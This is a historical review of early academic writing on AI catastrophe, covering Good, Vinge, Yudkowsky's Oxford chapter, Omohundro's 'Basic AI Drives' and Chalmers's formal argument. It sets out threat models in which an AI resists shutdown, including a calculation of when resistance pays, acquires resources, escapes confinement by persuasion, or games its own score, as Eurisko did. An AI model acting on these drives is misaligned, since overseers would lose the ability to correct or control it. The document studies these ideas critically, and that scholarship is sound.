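# Early academic publications on AI catastrophe, 2008 to 2013

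## The arguments before 2008 and the kinds of academic review

Between 2008 and 2013, arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) moved into edited academic books, conference proceedings and journals. According to these arguments, a machine able to improve itself might quickly pass human intelligence and pursue goals harmful to people, who might then be unable to control it. Little of this was new in 2008, as the central argument dates from around 1960. For more than a decade before 2008, the people who took it seriously had mostly worked on it in web documents and on mailing lists.

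An *intelligence explosion* is a rapid rise to far-above-human intelligence, as each generation of machines designs a more intelligent one. Many writers call the same event the *singularity*, though that word has also been used more loosely. *Superintelligence* is intelligence far greater than that of the most intelligent human. *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (1998), defines it as an intellect that far outperforms the ablest people in almost everything, including science, wisdom and social skills. Bostrom excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are not intellects and are much worse than one brain at many tasks, such as holding a conversation.

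### Good's argument

The statistician I. J. Good published the argument in *Speculations concerning the first ultraintelligent machine* (1965), which appeared in volume 6 of *Advances in Computers*, an Academic Press book series. He had given talks on the subject in October 1962 and January 1963.

Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. If people designed the first one, it could design a machine better than itself. Good did not spell out this step, but the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) did in *The Singularity*, which recast the reasoning as a formal argument. Each new machine could likewise design a better one. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence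 explosion, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Chalmers ended his quotation of Good's passage just before that proviso, and so did Uziel Awret (2012) in *Introduction*, the opening article of a journal symposium on Chalmers's paper. A philosopher who knew the passage only from these quotations would have read about the explosion without the condition about control.

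Good's argument does not justify the word "unquestionably". It supports the claim that each machine could build a better one, but it doesn't establish how much better or how long each round would take. If every improvement were half the size of the one before, the machines would keep improving forever without passing a fixed limit.

Good did answer a different objection, from B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good agreed that a machine of ordinary ability would be uneconomical. But he thought it fairly probable, though he gave no calculation, that if people could build one, they could build an ultraintelligent machine for twice the money.

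He was not gloomy about such a machine, and his first sentence makes human survival depend on building one *early*. He cited an estimate that the economist J. M. Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world, and suggested valuing the machine at a million times as much, a "megakeynes". He added that "the sign is uncertain", because the human race might become redundant. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the machine before the end of the twentieth century.

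In an IBM lecture six years earlier, *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, Good (1959) wrote that the outcome might be a Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Alan Turing had voiced a related worry in 1951, that even if people could keep thinking machines subservient by switching off the power at strategic moments, "we should, as a species, feel greatly humbled" (quoted in Yorick Wilks, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, 2019).

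Chalmers remarks that Good was an eminent academic but that his article was "largely unappreciated at the time". This may be partly because the intelligence explosion takes up only a few paragraphs near the start and a few lines of the conclusions, in a monograph of more than fifty pages that is mostly about how assemblies of neurons might store and recall meanings. Good found it curious that people so seldom made the point outside science fiction.

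### Science fiction, mailing lists and the Singularity Institute

The science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge, who also taught mathematics at San Diego State University, picked up the idea. In a recollection reprinted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he says that he first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982. In January 1983 he published a column of about 900 words in the magazine *Omni*. In *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography*, he calls the column his "first in-print fling" at the subject. He wrote in it that once people create intelligences greater than their own, the world will pass beyond human understanding. He was thinking partly of science fiction, arguing that an author who sets a story more than a century ahead needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

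A decade later, Vinge (1993) made the case at length in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, presented at a symposium sponsored by a NASA research centre and the Ohio Aerospace Institute. He said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He quoted Good, including the proviso, but complained that Good had not pursued the most disturbing consequences. Vinge argued that such a machine would be no more a tool of humankind than humans are the tools of rabbits.

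Vinge then argued against two safety measures: physical confinement and rules built into the machine's mind. He compared a confined machine to a person shut in a house with limited access to the outside, whose masters think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, that person could surely come up with "helpful advice" that would incidentally set them free. As for rules, he thought that any strict enough to be safe would also make the machine less capable than machines without them, and that competition would favour the more dangerous models. The confinement argument assumes that the machine would try to escape, and Stephen Omohundro (2008) later tried to explain why it would.

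Meanwhile, members of the Extropians mailing list, an internet forum for enthusiasts of radical technological change, were arguing about the weak point in Good's argument. In November 1996, in a thread headed *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, the economist Robin Hanson objected that getting smarter might become harder so fast that smarter beings would take longer over each step. Eliezer Yudkowsky, soon to be a central figure in this literature, replied with an argument based on computer speed. He assumed that researchers need two years of work to double the speed of computers. Once the researchers are themselves programs running on those computers, each doubling halves the calendar time that the next one takes. The doublings then take 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … years, which sums to 4, so computing power "goes to infinity" four years after machines reach human equivalence.

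Hanson answered that computer power does not equal smartness, and that the claim about doubling needed a more detailed argument. He had the better argument, because the arithmetic is sound but concerns speed, and it assumes that a doubling always takes the same amount of work, which he was questioning. Chalmers later treated the "speed explosion" and the intelligence explosion as logically independent, and noted that physical limits rule out infinity in any case. In 2012 the AI researcher Igor Aleksander raised a doubt similar to Hanson's original one, about diminishing returns, in the symposium that Awret edited.

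The list held a second long discussion of the singularity in September 1998, and Vinge took part. Hanson posted a selection on his university web page as *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (Finney, Hanson and colleagues, 1998). Two of the contributors, Hanson and the writer Damien Broderick, also wrote for the academic symposium in 2012.

By 2001 Yudkowsky was a research fellow at the independent Singularity Institute and had moved on to the question of what to do. He used the name *Friendly AI* for a machine intelligence designed so that its goals are and remain good for people. The short web introduction *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) describes it as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. Much of the difficulty is in keeping the goals good, since a machine that rewrites itself could also rewrite its goals. *Creating Friendly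 AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), the full treatment, was published by the Singularity Institute and covers the design features that a benevolent AI would need and how its psychology would probably differ from a human's.

Yudkowsky announced a 740-kilobyte draft to the Extropians in April 2001, before the official launch. A longer notice described it as an "open commentary" version, to be circulated "in the community first". Yudkowsky had written that he expected any regulations that emerged from Congress to be "completely unworkable". In *Critique of the SIAI Guidelines on Friendly AI*, which he posted on his own web page and dated 9 May 2003, Bill Hibbard (2003) objected that the institute had failed to see the importance of the political process, and called this a fundamental error. Yudkowsky replied on two mailing lists.

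By 2008 much of this discussion had moved to the blogs. Hanson and Yudkowsky argued there over how sudden an intelligence explosion would be, and the institute later published the exchange as a book, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). The institute also ran workshops and conferences, one of which led directly to a journal article by Chalmers, who says that an invitation to the 2009 Singularity Summit in New York spurred him to think further about the subject.

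### The academic exceptions

Chalmers names four academics who had discussed these ideas: the roboticist Hans Moravec (1988 and 1998), Bostrom (1998 and 2003), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter (2005) and Hanson (2008). Hofstadter had also organised symposia on superintelligent machines at Indiana University in 1999 and at Stanford in 2000. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had organised activities too.

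Bostrom's 1998 paper is an example of an early academic treatment. It appeared in a futures-studies journal, and a philosophy journal reprinted it in 2006. Bostrom multiplied about 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits a signal, and got an upper estimate of roughly 10¹⁷ operations a second for the brain. Moravec's estimate, based on the human retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest supercomputer of December 1997 reached 1.5 × 10¹². If computing power doubled every 12 to 18 months, a machine would match the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the upper one between 2015 and 2024. For the software, Bostrom looked to the brain's own learning methods, and he expected superhuman AI within the first third of the new century. Specialists can check such figures, but they settle little, since Chalmers thought hardware trends were a poor guide and saw finding the right algorithms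 as the main obstacle.

The two worlds also overlapped. *The Misfit Prodigy* (2025), a profile of Bostrom, describes him emailing and meeting fellow transhumanists. He co-founded the World Transhumanist Association in 1998.

Chalmers suggests that there were so few exceptions "perhaps" because the highly speculative flavour of the idea caused academic resistance, which he thinks a shame. This is a reasonable guess. One contributor to Hanson's web collection of *comments on Vinge's Singularity* thought Vinge's idea a worthy one but still placed it in a long tradition of musing about human transcendence, and a less friendly professor might have been more dismissive. But "resistance" implies that academics saw the arguments and rejected them. Chalmers cites no rejected manuscripts, and no journal could have considered a 740-kilobyte web document in that form.

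### What academic review certifies

The texts of 2008 to 2013 went through several kinds of vetting, and readers often run them together under the name of peer review.

The editor of a refereed journal sends a manuscript to specialists, usually two or three and usually anonymous, who recommend acceptance, revision or rejection. Acceptance means that a few competent readers found the work original enough and saw no fatal mistake, though they may have disagreed with it. That possibility matters more than usual for arguments about future machines, because a referee can check whether a conclusion follows from its premises but has no experiment to show whether the premises are true.

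A solicited commentary is a response to a published article (the *target article*), written at an editor's invitation. Being invited mainly means that the editor thought the person worth hearing. Referees may or may not see the commentary. The 2012 symposium in the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* began in a conversation between Chalmers and Awret, its guest editor, at a party after a consciousness conference. Awret reports receiving both "invited and submitted commentaries" and does not mention referees.

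The editors of a multi-author book choose the contributors and read their chapters. Some also send chapters to outside readers, and some publishers commission a report on the whole manuscript, but practice varies so much that the publisher's name is little guide to how a chapter was reviewed. Eden, Moor and colleagues edited one such book, *Singularity Hypotheses*, for a Springer series whose own editors came mostly from physics departments. In one chapter, Muehlhauser (2012), of the Singularity Institute, and Anna Salamon survey the arguments.

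Refereed conference papers count for more in computer science than in most fields. Members of a programme committee review submissions against a deadline, mostly just accept or reject them, and have little chance to require revisions. Acceptance means more when a conference rejects more papers, and a new conference in a small field may not reject many.

The table also includes three texts that later sections discuss: Yudkowsky's chapter on AI in the Oxford University Press book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom's article "The Superintelligent Will", and "Thinking Inside the Box", by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Bostrom, on confining a machine that only answers questions. "Not established" means that the review process is unconfirmed, so the text may still have been reviewed.

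| Date | Author | Venue | Kind of vetting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Yudkowsky | *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Oxford University Press | Chapter in an edited book; refereeing not established |
| 2008 | Omohundro | Proceedings of the first conference on Artificial General Intelligence | Conference paper; refereeing not established |
| 2010 | Chalmers | *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, vol. 17 | Not established |
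| 2012 | Awret (guest editor), with more than twenty commentaries | *Journal of Consciousness Studies*, vol. 19, two issues | Invited and submitted commentaries; refereeing not established |
| 2012 | Bostrom | *Minds and Machines* | Not established |
| 2012 | Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom | *Minds and Machines* | Not established |
| 2012 | Muehlhauser and Salamon | *Singularity Hypotheses*, Springer | Chapter in an edited book; refereeing not established |
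| 2013 | Hanson and Yudkowsky | Book from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (the renamed Singularity Institute) | Issued by the institute itself; outside review not established |

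## 2008: an Oxford book on catastrophes and a conference paper on AI drives

Good's argument leaves open what an ultraintelligent machine would try to do. In 2008 Yudkowsky took up that question in a chapter of an Oxford University Press book, and Stephen Omohundro, of Self-Aware Systems in Palo Alto, took it up in a ten-page paper for a new conference in Memphis.

### The book and its reception

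*Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Ćirković, 2008) collected essays on dangers that could bring death and destruction to the whole world. Baum (2009), reviewing the book in *Risk Analysis*, counted 25 authors and 22 chapters. The editors set the threshold for a global catastrophe at roughly 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage, so the term covers events far short of extinction. Contributors included the physicist Fred Adams, the American judge Richard Posner and Peter Taylor of the Lloyd's insurance market. The astronomer Martin Rees wrote the foreword.

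Thirteen of the chapters cover one risk each, and the editors grouped these into risks from nature, unintended consequences and hostile acts. Asteroids and super-eruptions are under nature, while nuclear war and bioterrorism are under hostile acts. AI is chapter 15, under unintended consequences, between pandemics and high-energy physics experiments. This placement fits Yudkowsky's argument, since he worried that people might build a dangerous machine by mistake.

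Appearing in a book alongside other catastrophes gave AI a standing that a web document could not. Baum was "particularly glad" that the editors had included "exotic" risks such as AI and nanotechnology, which lacked strong institutional support. But the chapters rest on very different evidence. Geologists and astronomers can estimate how often super-eruptions and large impacts happen, and Baum gives a figure of about once in at least 50,000 years. Yudkowsky offered no probability for an AI catastrophe, and said that no actuarial statistics or precisely confirmed model could supply one. He thought this made AI "more worrisome, not less". Ignorance alone doesn't support that conclusion, because the unknown probability could be low or high. His better reason was that many errors of judgement get worse when information is sparse.

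Neither Baum's review nor an unsigned one in *Disaster Prevention and Management*, titled *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2009), examined the AI argument. Baum summarized Yudkowsky's chapter in one sentence and wrote that some of the book's chapters were "clearly more authoritative than others", without naming any. The unsigned reviewer enjoyed the book and called it "risk assessment meets science fiction". The same review listed "hostile artificial intelligence run amok" among the book's subjects, although Yudkowsky had tried to describe the danger without hostility.

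That reviewer did single out Yudkowsky's other chapter, "Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgment of global risks", for its clear overview of why people underestimate dangers. It covers research by Daniel Kahneman, Amos Tversky and others on systematic errors of judgement. Yudkowsky regarded this research as "settled science" that an author need only quote. He urged people to read the chapter before the one on AI.

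### How the editors and others vetted the AI chapter

The web page for the Future of Humanity Institute's *Global Catastrophic Risks* quotes *Nature* as calling the book "a mine of peer-reviewed information". This is a reviewer's description, and it doesn't identify a referee for any chapter. How the editors chose their contributors is also unconfirmed.

There is good evidence of informal review, though. In his draft, Yudkowsky (2006) thanked thirteen people for comments and criticism, including Robin Hanson, the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and both editors. Yudkowsky told a mailing list in June 2006 that the editors had also asked him to quote particular people who held the views he was attacking. He had just posted drafts of both his chapters to several lists and invited readers to point out gross mistakes while he could still correct them.

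The draft of the AI chapter is dated 31 August 2006, and the book came out on 3 July 2008. Yudkowsky wrote in the draft that, as of January 2006, there were to the best of his knowledge "no existing major works to cite" on AI as a global catastrophic risk. If that sentence survived into print, it was already out of date when the book came out, because Omohundro's paper had appeared earlier in 2008.

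### Motives, intelligence and optimisation

Yudkowsky called his chapter "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" because he thought AI might also be the best protection against the other dangers in the book. He began with the habit of reading human motives into machines, which he traced to evolution. If a complex organ needs ten genes, and half the population carries each one independently, only one individual in 2¹⁰, or 1,024, will have the working organ, so natural selection can hardly favour it. Complex machinery, including the brain's, therefore has to be almost universal in a species. People can predict other people by imagining themselves in their place because human brains are built to the same plan.

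People who use this method get no warning when it fails. Yudkowsky's example was the old magazine cover on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and took this to be a property of hers, without reasoning about what attracts giant insects. Defending the picture by suggesting that advanced aliens might re-engineer themselves to like soft skin repeats the error, because an alien that likes hard shells has no reason to want the change. Yudkowsky also cited an experiment by Barrett and Keil (1996), in which subjects retold stories about a computer called Uncomp. Its sensors supposedly covered every square centimetre of the earth, but the subjects still slipped into describing it as if it had human limits.

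He argued that "artificial intelligence" covers an enormous range of possible minds, of which human minds are a tiny fraction, and that two AI designs might be less alike than a person and a petunia. This is a good argument against assuming that a machine will share human motives. It does not show that the machines people build will be alien, since engineers do not pick designs at random, and some engineers try to copy people.

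Yudkowsky thought people also underestimate what intelligence can do. They think of the difference between Einstein and an ordinary person, when the difference between a human and a mouse is more relevant. In his view, intelligence includes social skill and persuasion, which are also products of the brain, and it allowed people to invent guns. It seems no match for a gun only if it means being good at chess and mathematics.

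However, what an AI is able to do does not determine what it will do. Yudkowsky called the mistake of assuming otherwise the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake, after the argument that because a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities, the future will be full of them. This argument leaves out the premise that the machine would want to bake them. People leave out the same premise when they argue that a powerful AI will wipe out humanity, or cure diseases, because it could.

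To discuss machines without using human words such as "want", he defined an *optimization process* as "a system which hits small targets in large search spaces". Very few arrangements of a car's atoms make a working car, so a working car must come from an optimization process. Natural selection is also an optimization process, though it has no mind. An observer can predict the result of such a process without predicting its steps, just as a weak chess player can expect to lose to a master without knowing which moves the master will make.

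Yudkowsky argued that the field should choose a particular optimisation process whose good effects people could justifiably assert in advance. He considered it a bad question to ask what AIs in general will want. An engineer, similarly, can design one bridge to carry 30 tons without predicting what an arbitrary structure would carry.

Some people told Yudkowsky that friendly AI was impossible, because a machine able to rewrite its own code could break any constraint. He answered that being able to change one's motives is no reason to do so. He would not swallow a pill that made him enjoy murder, because he did not now want people to die. An AI might still change its motives by accident. To address this, he pointed to chip designers, who used machine-checked proofs to verify a chip with 155 million transistors. An AI might check its own modifications in a similar way, though he presented this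 only as a suggestion. Engineers can prove that a chip multiplies correctly because they can define multiplication, but nobody had written a definition of "good for people" that an AI's modifications could be checked against.

### Philosophical and technical failure

Yudkowsky divided the ways an attempt at Friendly AI might fail into two overlapping groups. In a *philosophical failure*, the makers try to build the wrong thing, so even success would not help anyone. In a *technical failure*, the system does not work as its makers think it does.

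Yudkowsky's example of philosophical failure was a programmer who builds a machine to bring about communism, or any other political system the programmer favours. The early communists expected it to make people happier and shorten their working hours. A programmer who shares that belief but gives the machine only the goal of communism has specified the means and left out the end. The machine will keep pursuing communism even if it learns that the system makes people miserable. Yudkowsky compared this with an AI built before the telescope by people who believed that the Sun goes round the Earth. If they understood inference well enough, their machine could correct their astronomy. A machine could also correct its programmer's politics, but only if the programmer gave it the end and let it work out the means.

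The example is slightly odd because the programmer's mistake is partly about facts. A purer case would be someone who has the wrong goal, which better information would not correct. Yudkowsky conceded that the boundary was thin and blamed this particular philosophical failure on a lack of technical knowledge.

Yudkowsky illustrated technical failure with a story about the US Army. Researchers trained a neural network, a program that learns a rule from examples, to distinguish photographs of camouflaged tanks in woods from photographs of empty woods. They had 100 of each, trained the network on half, and found that it classified the other half perfectly. In the Pentagon's tests, it did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty woods on sunny ones, and the network had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky warned in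 a footnote that the story might be apocryphal and that he had found no first-hand report.

The story still illustrates the real problem that more than one rule fits any finite set of examples. Testing a machine on further examples from the same source will not show which rule it has learned if the rules agree on all of them. Yudkowsky applied this to a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who suggested first teaching simple machines to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and then building what they learned into more powerful machines as innate values. Yudkowsky asked whether such a machine might count a microscopic picture of a smiley face as a smile, and fill the galaxy with these pictures.

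He worried that such a system would pass its tests. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people. Once it has the power to manufacture smiley faces in bulk, it can meet the same criterion that way instead, and by then its programmers may be unable to correct it. A clever machine would know what its makers had meant, but their code determines what it does, so this knowledge would make no difference unless they had managed to write code that acts on their intentions.

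### Hibbard's objections

Hibbard replied on the mailing lists in early June 2006, complaining that he had never proposed using networks like the army's, that a superintelligence would recognise expressions better than people do, and that he had since changed his approach. In a 2004 paper he had suggested that a machine should keep relearning what human happiness is, with people's agreement as the reward.

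Yudkowsky answered that many AI researchers had made similar mistakes, but mostly in conversation or by email. He said he had used Hibbard as the example because he wanted a quotation from a peer-reviewed journal and Hibbard had published the idea. Yudkowsky offered to add a footnote linking to Hibbard's side of the dispute, and the August draft includes one.

Hibbard wrote a short web page for that link, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006). In it, he accused Yudkowsky of assuming that the machine is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too unintelligent to tell a smiley face from a human face. He also objected that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, is a general framework that Yudkowsky had confused with one kind of algorithm.

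In his fullest reply, Yudkowsky distinguished between telling two things apart and classifying them the way someone wants. Any computer can tell two photographs apart by comparing their pixels. Suppose an AI learns from three human smiles, marked as positive, and a dozen pictures of dogs, cats, boats and a car, marked as negative. It is then shown new smiles, new dogs and some smiley faces. One rule classifies only the human smiles as positive, and another also includes the smiley faces. Both rules fit the training data perfectly, and nothing in the new pictures shows which rule the AI's makers wanted. He wrote that a neural network "the size of a planet" would have made the same mistake about the tanks.

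Hibbard responded three days later that people agree very widely on what counts as a human, and that a sufficiently intelligent machine would learn this consensus if its reward for learning classifications was agreement with people. His argument depends mostly on that condition, and Yudkowsky had already asked what would count as agreement, imagining tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" Hibbard was relying on the machine's intelligence to exclude them, but the machine would use its intelligence to meet whatever criterion its makers gave it.

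Yudkowsky had the better argument on this point, but Hibbard was right that a possibly apocryphal story and a cartoon example do not demonstrate a general result. They show how such a failure could happen, but not how likely it is in a system that people keep correcting as it grows. The exchange, which took place on public mailing lists, is also the most detailed criticism of the chapter on record from before its publication.

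### Slow progress, sudden results and the nuclear pile

The technical failure Yudkowsky described is most dangerous if a weak machine quickly becomes powerful, because its makers would have little time to notice the problem. Many people doubted this could happen because AI research had been so slow. Yudkowsky thought they were confusing the speed of the research with the speed of the AI it might produce, and he compared the case to nuclear physics.

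In 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of power from the atom as "moonshine". In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team built a pile of graphite and uranium in a squash court at the University of Chicago. Its chain reaction depended on *k*, the average number of further fissions caused by the neutrons from one fission. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. Fermi calculated that *k* would pass 1 between the 56th and 57th layers. The crew finished layer 57 on the night of 1 December, with neutron-absorbing control rods in place. The next day Fermi had the last rod withdrawn in steps, and after each step the neutron count climbed and then levelled off. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches, and the count kept climbing.

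Yudkowsky then put the comparison in figures. There is a huge difference, he wrote, between a self-improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. If each triggers *k* more, one improvement leads to *k*ⁿ improvements in the *n*th generation:

| | *k* = 0.9994 | *k* = 1.0006 |
|---|---|---|
| In generation 10,000 | about 0.0025 | about 400 |
| Total over all generations | 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994), or about 1,667 | no limit |
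| Long-run behaviour | dies out | doubles about every 1,155 generations |

The two values of *k* differ by about an eighth of one per cent. The physicists had added material steadily, layer by layer, and this produced an abrupt change in the result. Yudkowsky argued that years of slow work might similarly bring an AI to the point where its own improvements sustain each other.

The mathematics is right, and it answers the objection that slow research must lead to slow machines. But the analogy is weak evidence that AI has such a threshold. Counting fissions measures the reaction in the pile because each releases much the same energy, whereas improvements to a program vary in size. Suppose that each improvement triggers 1.0006 others, but that improvements get 0.1 per cent smaller with each generation. The number of improvements then grows forever, but their combined size is multiplied by 1.0006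 × 0.999, or about 0.9996, in each generation, so the total over all generations never exceeds about 2,500 times the size of the first. *k* above 1 would therefore not guarantee an explosion. Fermi could also calculate *k* from a theory and check it with instruments, while nobody could do either for self-improvement.

The pile's reaction also grew less abruptly than the comparison suggests. A little under one per cent of the neutrons from uranium fission emerge after a delay of seconds or longer. At *k* = 1.0006 the reaction cannot keep going without them, so it grows slowly enough for people to control with rods. An AI threshold might or might not have a similar brake, and we cannot tell which from the analogy.

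Besides the pile, Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect sharp jumps in intelligence. Evolution enlarged human brains gradually, to only about three times the size of chimpanzee brains, yet humans went from caves to skyscrapers. An impressive AI demonstration might also attract $100 million and pay for a thousand times the computing power. He concluded that sharp jumps were "possible, likely", and added that a safety plan that assumes them should also do no harm if they never happen.

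He then argued that physics would permit a brain a million times as fast as a human one, which could do a year of thinking in 31 seconds. He suggested that such a mind might order custom-made proteins by post and use them to build molecular machinery within about a week, though he stressed that this was only one path he could imagine. With that machinery, it could rearrange matter on a vast scale. It could harm people without any ill will, since they are "made out of atoms which it can use for something else". This is the most speculative part of the chapter, because it needs the million-fold speed, the biochemistry and the nanotechnology to work almost without trial and error.

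If one machine could gain so much so quickly, the outcome would depend on the first machine to do so, so Yudkowsky's plan required that machine to be Friendly. In his blog debate with Yudkowsky later that year, Hanson doubted that a single project could suddenly get so far ahead of the rest of the world.

Yudkowsky also thought that few AI researchers discussed safety because decades of failed promises had made it taboo to talk about human-level machines. In his view, people assumed that anyone working on Friendly AI was claiming to be able to build such a machine. He noted an exception in Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's standard textbook, which mentioned Good's intelligence explosion and called for more research. He feared that the field would end up with mature, powerful techniques, such as opaque neural networks, that could produce AI but were unsuitable for making it Friendly.

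### Omohundro's drives

Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that certain tendencies will appear in sufficiently advanced AI systems "of any design", including systems with harmless goals. Yudkowsky had warned against such claims about all possible minds. If Omohundro was right, very different machines would have a reason to act in some of the same dangerous ways, which was the premise missing from the cheesecake argument.

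Omohundro posted the paper on his website on 30 November 2007 and revised it in January. He presented it in Memphis on 3 March 2008 at the First Conference on Artificial General Intelligence, and it appeared in the proceedings, which Pei Wang, Ben Goertzel and Stan Franklin edited for IOS Press. One online bibliography lists the paper under a conference workshop on the "sociocultural, ethical and futurological implications" of AI. Organisers often review workshop papers separately from main-programme papers and less strictly, so this paper's inclusion in the proceedings does not show how closely reviewers examined it.

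Omohundro's opening example was a seemingly harmless robot that plays chess. He argued that without special precautions it would resist being switched off, break into other computers and acquire resources regardless of anyone's safety. He assumed only that the robot has a goal and chooses actions according to how well they serve it.

**Self-improvement.** A change to the robot's program affects every game it plays afterward, so even a small improvement is valuable. To judge whether a change is an improvement, the robot has to predict what the altered program would do. A goal-seeking system therefore has a reason to model its own operation and then improve it.

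**Rationality.** Among the things to improve are the system's own preferences, if they conflict. Suppose that it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, and will pay a little for each swap. It can pay three times and end up where it began. To avoid such waste, Omohundro argued, self-improving systems will clarify their goals and express them as a *utility function*, a rule that gives each possible outcome a number according to how good it is. The rational action is then the one with the highest expected utility:

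expected utility of an action = sum over outcomes of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (utility of the outcome)

He took this from standard economic theory, where it describes an ideally rational agent. People fall well short of that ideal, but he expected self-modifying machines to come closer.

**Protecting the utility function.** A system judges a proposed change to its goals by the goals it has now. Omohundro's example was an agent that loves books and could be altered to enjoy burning them. The altered agent would be content, but it would destroy books, so the present agent gives the change a very low score. Yudkowsky used the same reasoning in his murder pill example. Omohundro said that this reasoning holds for "almost all" systems and discussed exceptions. For instance, an agent might gain by adopting a taste for revenge, even when revenge harms it, and letting its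 rivals know, because this would make its threats believable.

**Protecting the measurement of utility.** A system that keeps an internal score of its success could raise the score without achieving anything. Omohundro cited Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat that rated its own rules by their success. One rule became the top-rated by listing itself among those responsible for other rules' discoveries. Omohundro argued that a rational system would guard against such counterfeits because they do nothing for its real goal. This argument holds only if the goal is something other than the score itself. A robot that values a high number on its scoreboard, rather than winning at chess, has reason to tamper with the scoreboard.

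**Self-protection.** A chess robot that expects to win 1,000 more games if it keeps running, and none if somebody unplugs it, will score being unplugged very badly, even if it has no fear of death. If resistance has a chance *p* of success, leaves the robot able to play on as before, and takes effort that would otherwise have won it *c* games, resisting increases its expected wins only when 1,000*p* is greater than *c*. A weak machine might therefore calculate that it should cooperate.

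A chess-playing robot has reason to acquire resources and use them efficiently, because every physical action and computation takes space, time, matter and energy. With more resources it can analyse more positions or play more games, and by wasting less it can do more of both with what it has. It has no reason to leave resources to the people already using them unless its utility function gives weight to those people.

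The last two drives directly threaten people, but a system needs more than a goal to have them. An ordinary chess program has a goal in the sense that it searches for winning moves, but it represents nothing beyond the board, so it has no preference about being unplugged. Omohundro's robot must have preferences about outcomes in the outside world over a long future, and it must model its own place in that world. This may be a fair assumption because he was writing about advanced systems, but an engineer could avoid it by building a system that is highly capable in a narrow domain. The economic theory does not justify this assumption, because it requires consistent preferences but does not specify what they are about.

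Omohundro also qualified the claim. He called these tendencies drives because they will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". He was therefore describing a default, which designers might overcome, and he ended with ideas for designing technology that would lead to a good future. The qualification makes the thesis more plausible but also harder to test. If an advanced system shows no interest in resources, a defender can say that somebody must have counteracted the drive. Some goals counteract a drive by themselves. The LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* entry gives the example of an AI whose goal is to use as few resources as possible.

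Mark Waser argued the opposite in a 2008 paper for a symposium of the main American AI society. He described ethics as an attractor in the space of intelligent behaviour, meaning that highly capable systems would tend towards it and so be less of a threat than Omohundro supposed. The argument has some force because cooperation is useful for almost any goal, and it fits a machine that is too weak to win a conflict. It is much less reassuring about a machine that can take what it wants at little risk, because such a machine gains little from anyone's cooperation.

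In a 2010 paper for the Singularity Institute, Carl Shulman examined what the drives imply for catastrophic risk. The EA Forum's *Basic AI drive* entry lists the paper among the main writings on the subject. In 2012 Bostrom restated the thesis more cautiously, as a claim about what agents with many different final goals are likely to pursue.

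## 2010: Chalmers gives the intelligence explosion a formal argument

Yudkowsky and Omohundro wrote mostly about what a very capable machine would do. Yudkowsky relied largely on analogies, such as the nuclear pile, when he discussed whether anyone would ever build one. In 2010, Chalmers, best known for his work on consciousness, turned Good's few sentences on the intelligence explosion into an argument with numbered premises.

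### From a conference talk to a journal

Chalmers started thinking about an intelligence explosion in the early 1990s, as a graduate student in Douglas Hofstadter's AI laboratory at Indiana University. He felt the idea was his own, though he later supposed he had picked it up from others. In 1996 he argued for the possibility on Australian television with the AI researchers Rod Brooks and Doug Lenat. He came across the word "singularity" a year later, on Yudkowsky's website.

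The Singularity Institute then invited Chalmers to its 2009 Singularity Summit, which KurzweilAI's *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009* (2009) announced for 3 and 4 October in New York. According to Popular Science's *Singularity Summit 2009* (2009), he told the audience that copying a brain was the wrong route to superintelligent AI and that people would have to evolve it instead. He also spoke at universities in the United States, India, Australia and Britain, and at the West Point military academy. Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute was one of two organisers of the Oxford talk, which Oxford Martin School's *Lecture* (2010) dates to 10 May 2010.

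A draft was online by then. In his announcement of it, which a sceptical blogger reprinted in *David Chalmers* (2010), Chalmers called himself "still an amateur on these topics" and asked for feedback.

The article fills 59 pages of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. It is classed as peer-reviewed in the Australian National University's records. That is better evidence of refereeing than exists for either of the 2008 texts, although the classification doesn't include who the referees were or what they asked Chalmers to change. Chalmers thanked six people for comments, three of whom (Marcus Hutter, Drew McDermott and Carl Shulman) later wrote for the 2012 symposium on the article.

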